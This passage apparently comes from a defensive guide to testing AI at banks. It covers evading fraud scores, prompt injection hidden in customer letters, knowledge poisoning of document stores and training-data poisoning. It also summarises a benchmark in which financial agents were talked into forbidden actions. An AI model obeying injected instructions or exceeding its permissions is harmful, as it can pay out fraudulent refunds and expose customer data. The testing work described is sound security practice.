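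Detailed scores also help with evasion. Suppose a thief lowers a payment from €900 to €700 and the bank still blocks it. The thief can't tell whether the change helped if the answer is only "blocked", but knows to continue if the score falls from 0.95 to 0.81. A reason such as "unusual hour" is even more useful because it identifies the field to change.

An answer of "approved" or "blocked" carries at most one bit of information, while a score with six decimal places can carry about 20 bits. Rounding the score makes copying the model slower, but an attacker can compensate with more queries, and attacks that need only the decision would still work.

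The scoring interface should give merchants and other outsiders only the decision. Testers can check what each kind of caller receives, including in error messages, and then send a long run of similar payments to see whether anyone notices. They should repeat the test with the payments spread over several accounts, because a limit on each account does little against an attacker with fifty accounts.

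Many systems already limit queries to prevent overload, the only purpose BaFin mentions for such limits. These limits are usually too high to prevent an attacker from copying the model. A limit of 100 queries a second still allows 8.6 million a day.

### Assistants that read documents

Suppose the example bank also has a language-model assistant that reads customers' letters about disputed payments, looks up their accounts and proposes refunds. A customer could hide an instruction to approve the refund in a letter. This attack, called prompt injection, is possible because the model receives the bank's instructions and the customer's letter as one stream of text and cannot reliably separate them.

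FS-ISAC distinguishes direct injection, in which the attacker types the instruction, from indirect injection, in which the model reads it in outside material such as a letter or a web page. The attacker can also break into a database that the model reads and leave the instruction there. If one model's output goes to another model, it can pass the instruction on.

Penetration testers test the assistant by putting harmless instructions in letters, attachments and web pages, such as a request to add a certain word to the summary. If the word appears, they check what a harmful instruction could have achieved, which depends mostly on the assistant's permissions. An assistant that can only draft a reply might produce a misleading letter, while one that can pay refunds might lose money.

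FS-ISAC uses the term "excessive agency" for giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than it should have. The refund assistant needs to read the account of the customer whose letter it is handling, but not other customers' accounts. Testers can ask it for another customer's balance. If the database blocks the request, the control works even when the injection succeeds. If only the assistant's instructions forbid it, a better-worded request may get through.

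Brauchler recommends keeping business rules and approvals independent of the model. At the bank, ordinary software could reject any refund larger than the disputed payment, whatever the assistant recommends.

Human approval is not always reliable. NCC Group's testers have found instructions hidden in blank space, images and unusual characters, where a reviewer would easily miss them. They have also seen approval screens that showed one action while the model carried out another. A tester can check for this mismatch by comparing what the reviewer approves with what reaches the payment system. The screen should take the amount and recipient from the payment order, not from the assistant's summary.

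Many assistants also search a store of documents and add the passages they find to the model's input. Someone who can edit this store can change the assistant's answers without hiding any instruction in the text. A false policy page stating that refunds under €5,000 need no investigation might be enough. BaFin calls this knowledge poisoning and recommends checking and validating the documents. Testers use an ordinary employee's account to try to add or edit a page. They also try to get a customer's upload into the same collection as the bank's policies.

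### A benchmark of financial agents

In *FinVault*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how often attackers could talk financial agents into breaking the rules. They built 31 simulated workplaces, covering tasks such as loan approval and insurance claims, each with a database that the agent could change. They built in 107 weaknesses based on real regulatory violations and wrote eight attacks on each, one per technique, for a total of 856. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took a forbidden action or otherwise triggered the weakness, so a suspicious-sounding answer was not enough.

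These are the results for six of the ten models:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Weaknesses exploited by at least one attack |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 50.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 37.6% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 27.1% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.6% | 55.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.4% | 20.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7% | 26.2% |

The second column matters more to a bank because a real attacker can keep trying until one technique works. Sonnet did better than Haiku by that measure, although a slightly larger share of single attacks succeeded against Sonnet.

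Attacks that gave the model a role to play generally worked better than those that disguised the request in code. Yang and colleagues also conclude that insurance tasks were the most vulnerable, but this was true of only three of the ten models. Their list of credit tasks includes one on insurance claims and one on money laundering, so comparisons between business areas are unreliable.

The researchers then tried three separate models designed to detect attacks. Llama Guard 4 caught the most attacks, 61%, but also flagged 30% of the 107 legitimate requests. At that rate, a bank with 10,000 legitimate requests a day would get about 3,000 false alarms daily. The detector with the lowest false alarm rate, 12%, caught only 22% of attacks.

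Most of the models date from 2025, so the results may not hold for newer ones. More importantly, the attacks came from the user's own requests, not from instructions hidden in documents. A low score is therefore weak evidence that an agent can safely read customers' letters, and a bank has to test that separately.

### Testing a system that a supplier runs

A supplier has good reason to refuse when a bank asks to attack its systems. Other customers often share the same servers, and a test that slowed or damaged those servers would affect firms that never agreed to it. The supplier may therefore allow the bank to test only the bank's own accounts and settings.

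How much the bank can test depends on where the system runs. If it runs on the bank's own computers, the bank can test everything from the model file to the network. If it runs in the bank's own section of a cloud service, the bank can test who has access, which systems the model can reach and how keys are stored, but usually not the infrastructure shared with other customers. If the supplier hosts everything, the bank can test only what it sends, what comes back and what its own systems do with the answer.

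The bank's own setup deserves the most attention because no supplier can test it. A supplier doesn't know whether the bank lets the assistant pay refunds, who can edit the assistant's document store, or whether an employee has left the access key in a notebook.

Supplier evidence can reasonably replace the bank's own attempt to break into the shared servers. A report by independent testers may be better, since the supplier can give them access that it would never give a customer. The report should state the version tested, the date, the parts left out and any weaknesses still open. A general security certificate is no substitute, because the auditor may never have considered prompt injection or a swapped model. Several customers could also commission one test together, which DORA permits for threat-led tests.

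An unannounced update can make an assistant more likely to follow instructions in a letter. The bank can detect this by running the same 100 letters, with harmless planted instructions, through the assistant every week. The assistant's answers vary from run to run, so a rise from two successful attacks to three means little, but a rise to 15 is a good reason to stop automatic refunds and call the supplier.

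A supplier could still be broken into in the future, whatever evidence it provides. FS-ISAC warns that an attacker who compromises a language-model provider may gain access to stored prompts, training data and document stores. The bank can limit the damage by removing card numbers and other details the model doesn't need before sending it anything.

### Wrong decisions without a break-in

A bank can pass a penetration test and still have a fraud model that is easy to evade. A thief who lowers a payment to €240 and waits until the afternoon gets it past the model, using the normal payment channel and a valid record. The model's signature is genuine, every permission is correct and the logs contain nothing unusual.

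Some attackers can poison a model's training data without breaking into any system. For example, a gang that repays 60 small loans to make its profile look safe has only submitted applications and paid its debts. A penetration tester would find no weakness in the lender's labelling tool, because every label was correct.

A failed break-in does not put an upper limit on the success rate, whereas 300 failed evasion attempts do. This is because penetration testers choose each step based on what they found in the last one, and a team with more time or a different idea might have got in.

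The fixes also differ. Better passwords and signed models would not have stopped the €240 payment, but a spending limit on new devices might have.
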